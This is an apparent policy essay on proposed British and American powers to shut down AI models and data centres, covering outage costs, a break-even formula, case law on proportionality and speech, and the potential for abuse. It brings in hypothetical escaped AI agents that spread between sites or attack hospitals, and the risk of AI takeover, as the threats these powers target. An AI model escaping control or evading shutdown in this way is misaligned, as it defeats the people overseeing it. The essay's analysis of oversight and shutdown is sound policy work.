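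The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025 was smaller. It began in a single cloud region, lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Ring's home security devices. CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* reports that it may have affected 70,000 organisations, more than 2,000 of them large. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports an estimate that American companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. The worst phase, which hit most customers in the region, lasted only about two and a half hours.

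In November 2026, a fault Microsoft introduced during a network upgrade took down email and other Microsoft 365 services in more than 70 countries. ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) reports that the outage affected courts, health care, airlines and banks. British police could not receive crime reports online, and a judge in Manchester sent a jury home. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports that the severe disruption lasted about 18 hours and the whole event about 38.

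Those insurance figures cover only part of the damage. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's CrowdStrike losses. If the same share applied to the Microsoft outage, the total loss would be between $0.5 billion and $7 billion. Anderson Economic Group estimated that this outage and others around the same time, including banking and air travel failures unrelated to Microsoft, cost the United States more than $6 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026).

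Some of these losses are only delays. In SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026), the economist Kevin Sylwester argues that an outage won't have a big overall effect if activity rebounds the next day, and doubts that anyone will find a blip in the data six months later. That is probably right about emails and most purchases, but it is less true of cancelled flights and doesn't apply to injuries. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that 15 guests were hurt at a German theme park hotel because the outage had blocked chlorine alerts. Estimates of business losses leave out physical harm, which could be the most serious result of closing a site that hospitals use.

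A deliberate shutdown could also last longer than an accidental one. After an accident, engineers restore service as soon as they can, but under Sobel's amendment a data centre would have to meet conditions before it reopened. For a closure of the same size, the AWS figure is therefore more likely too low than too high.

### One model, one site or one provider

Stopping one model is usually the cheapest kind of shutdown because customers can switch to another. When a US export order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the models had been on sale for only three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so few businesses could have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model that companies had used in their products for a year would cost much more.

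The closest comparison to a shutdown order against a single site is the power failure at Google's London data centres on 20 October 2026. It hit one of the three zones in Google's London region and lasted just under eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). The digital bank Revolut had trouble with card payments and cash withdrawals, and some Lloyds and HSBC customers had trouble reaching their accounts, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. Royal Mail noticed the problem but delivered letters and parcels as usual.

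The effects also spread beyond the zone that lost power. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) warned of errors and network problems in the rest of the London region, and EconoTimes reports that Revolut listed 27 partly unavailable services in Singapore. A minister who shut down one British data centre might not know in advance which customers or countries would be affected. A-Team Insight warns that trading, settlement and risk systems may depend on the same infrastructure, so a blunt shutdown could create new dangers in financial markets.

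The cost rises again if a whole provider fails, because many customers keep their backups with the same company. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that drone strikes damaged Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and that customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. They could not have done that if all of Amazon's sites had been down.

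Advance notice of a shutdown would give customers time to move their work elsewhere, making the closure much cheaper, but it might also give an escaped agent time to move.

A plausible guess is that closing one large shared site for a day would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that halting a major provider would cost several billion. The average cost of an outage to a single company is a poor basis for such guesses. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites about $900,000 an hour from Splunk, which sells monitoring software. But even if the 2,000 large organisations affected by the AWS outage had borne the entire loss that Parametrix estimated, they would have lost at most about $325,000 each, on average, over the whole 15 hours.

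### How reliance on agents raises the cost

People who lose access to a chatbot can usually write their own emails. A company that has handed its invoicing to AI agents may no longer have enough staff who know how to do it. An abrupt stop could also leave jobs half finished, such as a payment sent but not recorded. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and tells organisations to plan for one.

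TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that companies keep a second model ready. This works well for a single company, but if the government stopped one of the most popular models, its customers would all turn at once to the same few alternatives, whose providers might not have enough chips to serve them. An agent set up for one model may also make mistakes when it runs on another.

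Model failures already disrupt businesses. Haranas's list of the year's ten biggest cloud outages includes several failures of Anthropic's Claude in August and one of Google's Gemini. The cost of a shutdown will probably keep rising as companies give agents more work. But agents with access to more systems can do more damage, so the harm that a shutdown might prevent will rise too.

### What the power costs when nobody uses it

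A shutdown power would cost companies and the government money every year, whether or not there was an emergency. They would have to pay for the equipment and exercises in Sobel's amendment, and for the records companies would need to keep if officials were to order anything narrower than closing a building. If 500 sites each spent $200,000 a year on these, the total would be $100 million a year. Those numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that the equipment and drills would be cheap compared with a major outage.

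The equipment could also malfunction. Google blamed its London outage on a cable fault followed by a misconfigured automatic controller, according to Haranas. In February 2026, an automated cleanup job at the internet company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every network route of a certain kind, causing a six-hour outage. A switch that can turn off an entire building could fail in a similar way. Operators might therefore prefer exercises that don't cut the power, though these would be a weaker test.

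A shutdown would also cost customers money that they could not count on recovering. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that contracts and insurance give companies little relief in a widespread outage. Howard explains that insurance covers an event like the Microsoft outage only if the policy extends to accidental failures at an outside provider. A government order might not count as an accidental failure, so cautious customers would pay for more backup.

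The amount of investment the power would deter is harder to estimate. Suppose there was a 2% chance each year that ministers would wrongly close one of 500 British data centres. If every site was equally likely to be chosen, each would face a risk of one in 25,000 a year, which is probably far lower than its risk of an ordinary power failure. That shouldn't put many investors off. But sites that run leading AI models would face much more than an equal share of the risk, and those are the sites governments most want to attract. A vague legal test would deter more investment, because investors can't put a price on a risk that depends on a future minister's judgement. Still, losing a project costs a country less than the project's full price, since some of the money and workers would go to other uses.

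### A break-even rule

These costs can be combined into a simple test of whether the power is worth having. It needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance of a real emergency in a given year.
- *H* is the harm the emergency would do.
- *e* is the share of *H* that the power would avert, beyond what companies and existing laws would avert anyway.
- *C* is the cost of one shutdown.
- *w* is the chance of a wrongful shutdown in a given year.
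- *K* is the yearly standing cost.

In a real emergency, the power averts harm worth *eH*, but the shutdown costs *C*, so the net gain is *eH* − *C*. This happens with probability *p*. Every year the country also pays *K* and runs the risk of a wrongful shutdown, which costs *wC* on average. The power pays for itself if

*p*(*eH* − *C*) > *wC* + *K*

or, provided that *eH* is greater than *C*, if

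*p* > (*wC* + *K*) / (*eH* − *C*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an emergency would do $1,000 billion of harm and a shutdown would cost $5 billion, which is close to Parametrix's main estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. A wrongful shutdown has a 2% chance of happening each year, or about one every 50 years, and the standing cost of the power is $0.1 billion a year. The expected yearly cost is then 0.02 × 5 + 0.1, or $0.2 billion. If the power averts a tenth of the harm in an emergency, its net benefit is 100 − 5, or $95 billion. Dividing 0.2 by 95 shows that the power is worth having if the yearly chance of an emergency is above about 0.2%.

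The table also gives results for a narrower order, such as one telling a developer to stop a single model. Its invented cost is $0.2 billion, and officials have a 10% chance of getting it wrong each year, five times the chance for the broader order.

| Share of the harm averted (*e*) | Yearly chance needed, broad order | Yearly chance needed, narrow order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 1.2% |
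| 0.005 | No probability is enough | 2.5% |

The result depends far more on how much harm the power averts than on how often officials order wrongful shutdowns. Doubling the rate of wrongful shutdowns raises the first threshold for the broad order only from about 0.2% to 0.3%. Cutting the share of harm averted from a tenth to a hundredth raises it to 4%. With these figures, someone who put the yearly chance of an emergency at 1% should still support the broad power if wrongful shutdowns doubled, but oppose it if it averted only a hundredth of the harm.

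Narrow orders do better in every row, even with many more mistakes, because each mistake costs much less. That is a good reason to prefer them wherever they would work. But a narrow order can't avert as much harm if copies are running outside the developer's control, so the same value of *e* won't always suit both columns.

A system that could do $1,000 billion of damage would probably be harder to stop than one that could do $100 billion, so the power would probably avert a smaller share of the larger harm. If it averted 30% of the smaller harm, the broad order would be worth having at a yearly chance of 0.8%, compared with 4% if it averted 1% of the larger harm. Supporters may therefore have a better case when they talk about attacks on the electricity grid than about superintelligence.

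The rule slightly understates the case for the power because it assumes that officials would order a shutdown in every real emergency, even one that a shutdown could not stop. Officials who recognised such cases would avoid the cost of a shutdown, but they might not be able to recognise them in time.

### Precaution against catastrophe

The break-even rule treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would pay more than $10 billion to avoid that chance, particularly if the damage was permanent. Applying the rule also requires a figure for *p*, and informed people disagree widely about it.

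In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends two narrow versions of the precautionary principle for problems like this. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic, regulators may take special measures against it even when they can't estimate its probability reliably. And if a harm would be irreversible, it is worth paying extra now to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares. In both cases, regulators must still consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. Sunstein rejects the broad version of the principle, on which regulators should act against any possible harm without waiting for proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that it gives no guidance, because acting and not acting both create risks and so it forbids both.

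A shutdown power is fairly similar to an option, because a government that bears the standing cost of keeping it can wait for better evidence before shutting anything down. Most of the harm from a mistaken shutdown is also reversible, since operators can turn the servers back on, whereas people might never regain control of a superintelligence. These points support having the power more than using it readily. They also depend on whether cutting off computing would work when needed.

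One objection is that precaution also counts against giving dangerous powers to the state. A government might use a shutdown power to silence its opponents, and might do lasting harm if it used the power to stay in office. Sunstein would have to take this objection seriously, because he accepts that there can be irreversible losses on both sides of a decision, and *Laws of Fear* includes a chapter on frightened governments that restrict liberty too much.

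Supporters can reply that the two worst cases need not be equally likely or equally bad, and that Parliament can reduce the danger of abuse without giving up the power. They can add that British ministers already have sweeping emergency powers, so a new one would increase the danger only a little, but those existing powers also reduce the benefit of a new one. The break-even rule can account for abuse by adding its expected yearly harm to the top of the fraction. A one in 1,000 chance each year of an abuse that did $100 billion of harm would add $0.1 billion and raise the threshold for the broad order from 4% to 6%. These figures are also invented, and it is debatable whether anyone can put a price on losing a free election.

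Another objection is that the possibility of extinction outweighs every other consideration. Suppose that *H* is the death of all eight billion people, valued at $1 million each, and that the power would avert only a thousandth of that expected harm. With the other figures for the broad order unchanged, the power would be worth having if the yearly chance of such an emergency was above one in 40,000. If *H* also includes everyone who might have lived in future, it can be made so large that almost any chance is enough, and the same reasoning could justify closing every data centre in the world tomorrow.

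Philosophers know this problem from Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely he thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, but a government that ignored a thousand small risks one at a time might be ignoring a large risk overall. Anyone who counts only the tiny chances of disaster that favour the shutdown power will also always find it justified, because they leave out the tiny chance that a shutdown would disable an AI system that was protecting people from something worse.

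The supporters' best reply is that they aren't relying on tiny chances. Someone who agrees with Christiano that there is a high risk of an AI takeover is in a very different position from Pascal and can reasonably want expensive precautions. But this answers the objection only for *p*. The chance that the power would stop a superintelligence could still be tiny, and multiplying it by an enormous *H* would bring the same problem back. Supporters who appeal to extinction therefore need evidence that a shutdown order would have a real chance of stopping such a system.

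## What do human rights and constitutional law require of such a power?

A shutdown power could do more good than harm and still be unlawful, because judges also ask whom an order harms and whether officials had a less restrictive option. British and European law would probably allow an order to stop one dangerous model, but a minister who closed a shared data centre without considering its other customers could easily lose in court. In the United States, Congress could probably grant a power like the one in Lieu's bill, but a president who acted without Congress would have a much weaker legal case.

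### The four-stage test

British courts take their test of proportionality from a case about an Iranian bank. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the whole British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The bank won in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). Lord Sumption's judgment set out four requirements:

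1. The aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right.
2. The measure has a rational connection to that aim.
3. No less intrusive measure would have done the job.
4. The measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests, given how severe its consequences are.

The third stage of the proportionality test is less strict than it looks. Lord Reed asked whether officials could have used a milder measure "without unacceptably compromising" their aim, as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains. A minister therefore need not try a milder measure that would probably fail.

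The Treasury lost by five votes to four because it never justified singling out one Iranian bank when others posed the same risk and faced lighter measures. A minister who closed one data centre but left the same dangerous model running in four others would have similar difficulty justifying the choice.

The bank also won, by six votes to three, because the Treasury should have let it object before the order took effect. The government has no such duty if consultation would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose, which could often be true when an AI agent is spreading. But the operator of a data centre is usually not the government's opponent, and in a ten-minute phone call it might explain that staff could isolate the machines running the agent without closing the site. Ministers would therefore need a good reason not to call first.

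The test applies when officials interfere with certain rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British ministers to respect. The two that matter most here are Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information, and Article 1 of the First Protocol, which protects possessions, including those of companies. States may, in the general interest, control how owners use their property. Article 6 adds a right to a fair hearing before an independent court when someone's civil rights are in dispute. Shutting down a company's servers would nearly always affect its property, but the effect on expression would depend on what the servers were doing.

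In a war or an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", a government can formally suspend some of these duties, including those on expression and property, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It would therefore still have to justify the scale of a shutdown.

### How far judges would trust the minister

In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court explained how much weight judges should give to ministers' views. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, and detained a yacht in London. The court rejected challenges to both measures. The majority held that judges must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, not just whether a minister followed a sensible process or reached a rational conclusion. But judges must also give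 ministers a wide margin of judgement on national security, because ministers answer to the public and have access to experts and secret information.

That margin has limits, because the majority saw no reason why ministers should be better than a court at assessing how sanctions affect the people concerned. In an AI case, judges would probably accept a minister's assessment that an agent threatened the electricity grid, but form their own view of how the shutdown affected a payroll company in the same building.

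The majority also judged the sanctions on the evidence available at the time of the hearing, because ministers had kept them under review. If a court took the same approach to a data centre, a closure that was justified at first could become disproportionate within days, once engineers had found the agent's machines.

Some judges would be less trusting. Lord Leggatt expressed "profound" disagreement in the 2025 case, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*.

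### Blocking one website and hitting others

The closest European cases on shared infrastructure are about websites. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered the blocking of a site whose owner faced charges of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecoms authority said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, a service that hosted many unrelated websites. The court agreed the next day. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published academic work on Google Sites, lost access to his own site and still couldn't reach it nearly three years later, although prosecutors had apparently dropped the original case.

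In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Yıldırım. It accepted that a state may sometimes block material before a trial, but only under a law that tightly controls the scope of the block and provides effective review. The Turkish court had relied on the telecoms authority's recommendation without checking whether a narrower block was possible. Turkish law hadn't required it to check, or to consider how much lawful information would become inaccessible.

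The second case is even closer to a data centre shutdown. In December 2012 the Russian authorities blocked the numerical internet address of a website with a collection of cannabis-themed folk stories. Vladimir Kharitonov's website, which carried news about electronic publishing, shared that address because both sites used the same American hosting company. The block also cut off his site to readers in Russia for about three months.

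In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Kharitonov's website had been blocked because of an "incidental connection, at the infrastructure level" with someone else's content. Russian law didn't require the regulator to check which other sites used the same address, although a common internet tool could have listed them. Nobody had to warn the owners of those sites, and no court or other independent body had approved the block. One campaign group told the judges that Russia was blocking about 6.5 million internet resources in June 2017, and that 97% of them were not the intended targets.

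Both governments lost on a requirement that comes before the four stages. The Convention requires any interference with expression to be "prescribed by law", and the judges decided that the laws gave officials too much freedom and other people too little protection. A government can therefore lose because of how Parliament wrote the power, even if the official using it had a serious aim.

### Suspending the internet altogether

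India's leading case concerned a much larger shutdown. In August 2019 the authorities restricted movement and communications, including the internet, in Jammu and Kashmir just before the government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the restrictions. According to The Leaflet's *The Sweet Taste of Liberty*, the judges held that the constitution protected online speech and trade, but they did not decide whether there was a right to internet access.

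The Supreme Court of India (2020) ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely. The government had to publish its orders so that people could challenge them, and to consider whether a less intrusive measure would work. The rules already required a committee to review each suspension within five working days. The court added further reviews at least every seven working days to check that the suspension was still proportionate.

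The government argued that it lacked the technology to block only some services. The judges replied that accepting this would give it "a free pass" to cut off everything every time. They said it should at least have tried to find out whether it could block social media alone. British ministers could face the same objection if they closed a data centre because nobody had worked out how to isolate one customer.

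The ruling was weaker in practice. It allows even a complete shutdown if it is temporary, necessary and proportionate, according to the summary in Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020). The judges didn't order the government to restore service at once, and the authorities restored only part of it four days later, according to CPJ (2020), a press freedom group. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that most of the state governments responsible for India's later shutdowns still didn't publish their orders.

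The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) is stricter. Its report *Internet shutdowns* (2022) covers government disruption of online communication, from slowing mobile data to cutting off whole countries. It concludes that blanket shutdowns "can never be justified", because they stop many lawful activities and can prevent people from calling for help. Shutting down a single communications service might be acceptable, but only in the most exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. The report also warns that a law is probably too vague if it cites only national security or public order and doesn't specify when a shutdown is allowed. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Says Any Internet Shutdown Should be Authorized by Court*, the office wants judges to approve any shutdown. The OHCHR report doesn't bind British or American courts, but lawyers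 challenging a shutdown would quote it.

### Is an AI shutdown like an internet shutdown?

Closing a data centre to stop an AI agent could also take newspapers, campaign websites and private messages offline. The customers who lost service would be in much the same position as Kharitonov. An order aimed at the agent and not at anybody's speech would fall outside the UN office's definition of an internet shutdown, which covers only intentional disruption of communication. But that aim probably wouldn't help the government at the European Court of Human Rights, since Turkey and Russia weren't aiming at Yıldırım or Kharitonov either.

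The analogy to an internet shutdown is much weaker for an order against one model. People who lose access to a chatbot can still write, publish and read whatever they like, and most can switch to another model, so the order doesn't directly silence anyone. Its purpose is also different. A government that cuts off the internet during a protest wants to stop people communicating, whereas an order against a rogue agent is meant to stop the agent from breaking into computers.

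Users could still argue that the order interferes with their freedom to receive information, since Article 10 covers the means of communication as well as the content. Being able to switch to another model wouldn't completely defeat that argument, because Russia argued that Kharitonov could have published on other platforms and still lost. But Kharitonov lost access to his own publication and its four-year archive, which is worse than having to use a different chatbot. A court would probably treat the interference as slight unless people depended on the model to communicate, for example as a speech aid for disabled users.

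This assumes that officials are really responding to what a model does. If they shut down a model because it criticised the government, the case would be about censorship, and the internet cases would be directly relevant again.

### American law on speech

American courts don't use the four-stage test. Scholars disagree about whether an AI model's output is speech, and the courts disagree with many of them. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects it, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's output doesn't express what any person means to say, because its developers neither choose the words nor know them in advance. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's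 suicide, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so a developer might not need to show that a model's output expresses what any person means to say.

American appeals courts have accepted that programmers can express ideas in computer code, but they have also let the government regulate what the code does. A developer who claimed free-speech protection for a model's weights would have a weaker case than a programmer who published readable code, because almost nobody can read weights as a statement of ideas.

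The government may not have to win either argument. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that New York could close an adult bookshop over prostitution on the premises without violating the First Amendment. The shop sold protected books, but the state was responding to conduct unrelated to them. The same reasoning may apply to an AI agent that breaks into hospital computer systems, because breaking in is conduct even if the agent writes text while doing it.

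*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also helps the government. The Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The judges assumed that the law affected speech, and accepted that stopping China from collecting Americans' data was a good enough reason for it that didn't depend on the content of the videos. But Congress had studied that danger for years and given the owner months to sell, while an emergency order would be issued without such long study or notice.

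Lieu's bill mostly regulates conduct, which should help it survive a constitutional challenge. Its biggest speech problem is its reference to terms of service. A company must be able to suspend any account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and an emergency order may require it to do so. Terms of service often prohibit speech that the law protects. The order would still have to be proportionate to a real incident, and Congress could remove most of the problem by deleting the reference.

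### Property, hearings and compensation

The Constitution normally requires a hearing before the government takes away someone's property, but not in an emergency. The most relevant case is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to stop mining immediately when it endangered the public. A mine's owner could ask for temporary relief afterwards, and officials had to answer within five days.

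Lieu's bill follows a similar pattern. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to respond, and the company could take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days of receiving it. The timing looks constitutional. The bill is less attractive in treating a failure to respond as a refusal, because a company could lose without learning why.

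The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but stopping a business from using its property often doesn't count as taking it. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners would move to more useful work, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. But in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to pay after taking over a coal mine to prevent a strike. The difference was that officials had taken possession of the coal mine but had only ordered the gold mines to stop operating.

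Lieu's bill doesn't provide compensation, and a developer probably wouldn't get any, because it would keep its model and its computers. The developer's customers would have an even weaker claim. If officials took over a data centre and ran it themselves, the owner's claim would be much stronger.

### Presidents acting without Congress

In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most US steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to presidential power. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes.

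Lieu's bill would put a shutdown order in the strongest category. At present, a president who ordered a purely domestic shutdown would have to rely on an older law, and judges may read that law narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act didn't let the President impose tariffs, although it lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency. Courts could similarly hold that a law about electricity or defence production doesn't let a president switch off a domestic AI system.

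A failed bill might leave the President worse off than no bill. Part of the case against Truman was that in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a power to seize factories and decided against it. A company's lawyers would make the same argument if Congress voted down Lieu's bill, though it would be much weaker if the bill lapsed without a vote.

### Sobel's clause through the four stages

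NC12, Sobel's amendment, is strongest at the first stage, because preventing large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to life is clearly important enough to justify limiting some rights.

The second stage would depend on where the agent was running. An operator could use the government's own objection that Britain can't switch off models abroad. But the connection between the order and its aim doesn't have to be perfect. In the Shvidler case, the Court of Appeal accepted that freezing one person's assets could contribute to the combined pressure on Russia. An order that slowed an agent down would therefore probably pass, but an order to close a British data centre after the agent had moved entirely abroad would not.

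NC12 is weakest at the third stage, at least when the minister closes a whole building. The clause lets the minister stop an AI system instead, but doesn't require them to consider doing so. Suppose an agent is attacking hospitals from 20 rented servers in a building with 400 customers. If the operator can switch off those servers within minutes, closing the building is plainly excessive. If nobody can tell which servers the agent is using, closing the building may be the only option that works, and a court would probably accept that.

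At the fourth stage, NC12 has one good safeguard. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* requires the minister to give Parliament the order and the reasons for it within seven days, and to try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Russia's regulator didn't have to give reasons. But NC12 sets no end date for a shutdown, doesn't require notice to the building's other customers, and keeps a data centre closed until its operator has completed the required follow-up work.

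An operator that obeys a shutdown order at once could have fewer rights under NC12 than one that officials have to force to comply. After using the enforcement powers against a suspected offence, the minister must tell the operator about its right to apply to the High Court, which can award compensation. The original shutdown order carries no such right. An operator that obeyed could still seek ordinary judicial review, but that rarely leads to compensation. Sanctions law is harsher, since it normally allows damages only for bad faith and caps them at £10,000, so the lack of compensation alone probably wouldn't make NC12 unlawful.

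Ministers could fix most of these faults in the regulations that NC12 would allow them to make. The Human Rights Act would also require them to act proportionately, though the clause doesn't say so. But the Turkish and Russian cases suggest that such a general duty isn't enough. If neither the clause nor the regulations required the minister to check who else used a building, a customer could argue that the closure wasn't properly "prescribed by law", however serious the emergency.

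### Lieu's bill through the four stages

The Convention doesn't apply in the United States, but its test is useful for comparing the two proposals. Lieu's bill is strongest at the third stage, where NC12 is weakest. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident and lets the Secretary suspend a single account. When writing the rules for companies, the Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

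The bill does fairly well at the second stage too, because a developer can usually stop a model it is running. The connection would be weaker if the dangerous copy were on someone else's computers.

At the fourth stage, the company would have to warn users as far as practicable. Kharitonov got no such warning. Only the company could use the bill's appeal process, so a hospital that relied on the model would need another route to court. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to publish the order. It also doesn't limit how long an order lasts, and an indefinite order would be hard to defend once the developer had fixed the fault.

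The bill is weakest at the first stage. Its definition of loss of control doesn't require harm, so a judge might accept that the aim is important in general but doubt that it justifies shutting down a popular model over a trivial incident. The requirement of proportionality should prevent such an order, so the bill depends heavily on officials taking it seriously.

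## How could the power be abused, and which safeguards would limit that?

An official could abuse a shutdown power by using a real but minor incident to cut off the computing of a company the government disliked, or by threatening to do so. AI systems misbehave often enough that the official would rarely have to invent an emergency. Sobel's amendment and Lieu's bill both offer some protection against this, but neither requires anyone outside the government to approve an order or makes orders expire.

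Civil libertarians can accept everything supporters say about the danger of AI and still object to a shutdown power, because governments have misused emergency powers many times, whereas a catastrophic loss of control of AI has never happened. Lieu, a Democrat, wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it does, President Trump's Secretary of Homeland Security will be the first to hold the power, and nobody knows who will hold it after the 2028 election. Many people now use a few AI models to write, research and organise, so an official who could switch those models off would have leverage over companies that influence what people read.

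### How officials have used other off switches

Access Now, a digital rights group, recorded 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, more than half of them in Myanmar and India. The most common triggers were armed conflict (103 shutdowns) and protests (74). Governments usually cite public safety, national security or the spread of false information. Some have also cut off the internet during school exams to stop pupils cheating, which suggests that governments can easily start using an emergency measure for routine problems.

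Many of those governments face weak courts, so their record is a poor guide to what British or American officials would do. But officials in both countries have done similar things on a small scale. On 11 August 2011, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system expected a protest in its San Francisco stations over a fatal police shooting, so it switched off the underground mobile phone equipment in four stations for about three hours. This stopped protesters from coordinating and passengers from calling for help. In April 2019, police had Transport for London turn off the wifi in Underground stations during climate protests.

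BART's managers said they were worried about safety on crowded platforms, and they may well have been. They also owned the equipment and needed nobody's permission. In 2013 California passed a law that generally requires officials to get a court order before interrupting communications. In an extreme emergency they can act first but must go to a judge within hours.

The BART shutdown drew attention to Standard Operating Procedure 303, a federal procedure for how officials and phone companies should shut down mobile networks in an emergency, such as when somebody might use a phone to set off a bomb. The government adopted it after officials cut off mobile service in New York's road tunnels in July 2005 without warning the phone companies. It was better than having no procedure, but the government kept it secret.

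The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for a copy. It won in 2013, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The government had argued that publication could endanger lives, partly because someone who learned how officials verified one another's identities could impersonate them and interfere with a shutdown. That is a good reason to keep the verification method secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the questions officials must answer before they cut off a city's phones.

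### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Congress had a similar argument in June 2010, when Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed letting the President declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical networks to take protective measures. Opponents called this an internet kill switch. The sponsors replied that the President already had broader powers under the Communications Act of 1934.

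In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for about five days during mass protests. The senators' next version stated that no official had the authority to shut down the internet. Neither version became law.

The 2010 bill had a better time limit than the proposals of 2026. As amended in committee, it would have made emergency measures lapse after 30 days unless the President renewed them, and would have required Congress's approval for them to continue past 120 days. Drawing on the 2011 version, Parliament or Congress could also usefully add a sentence prohibiting any shutdown order based on the opinions or lawful information in a model's output.

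### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most relevant recent case is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to back down over its concern that the military could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

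The government used two laws against Anthropic, and courts reached opposite results on them. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. The Defense Department told the appeals court in Washington that the risk designation under review there was a separate action under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

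Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the law required Hegseth to try less intrusive measures first, and that a department unhappy with a model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

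The ruling may not be final. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

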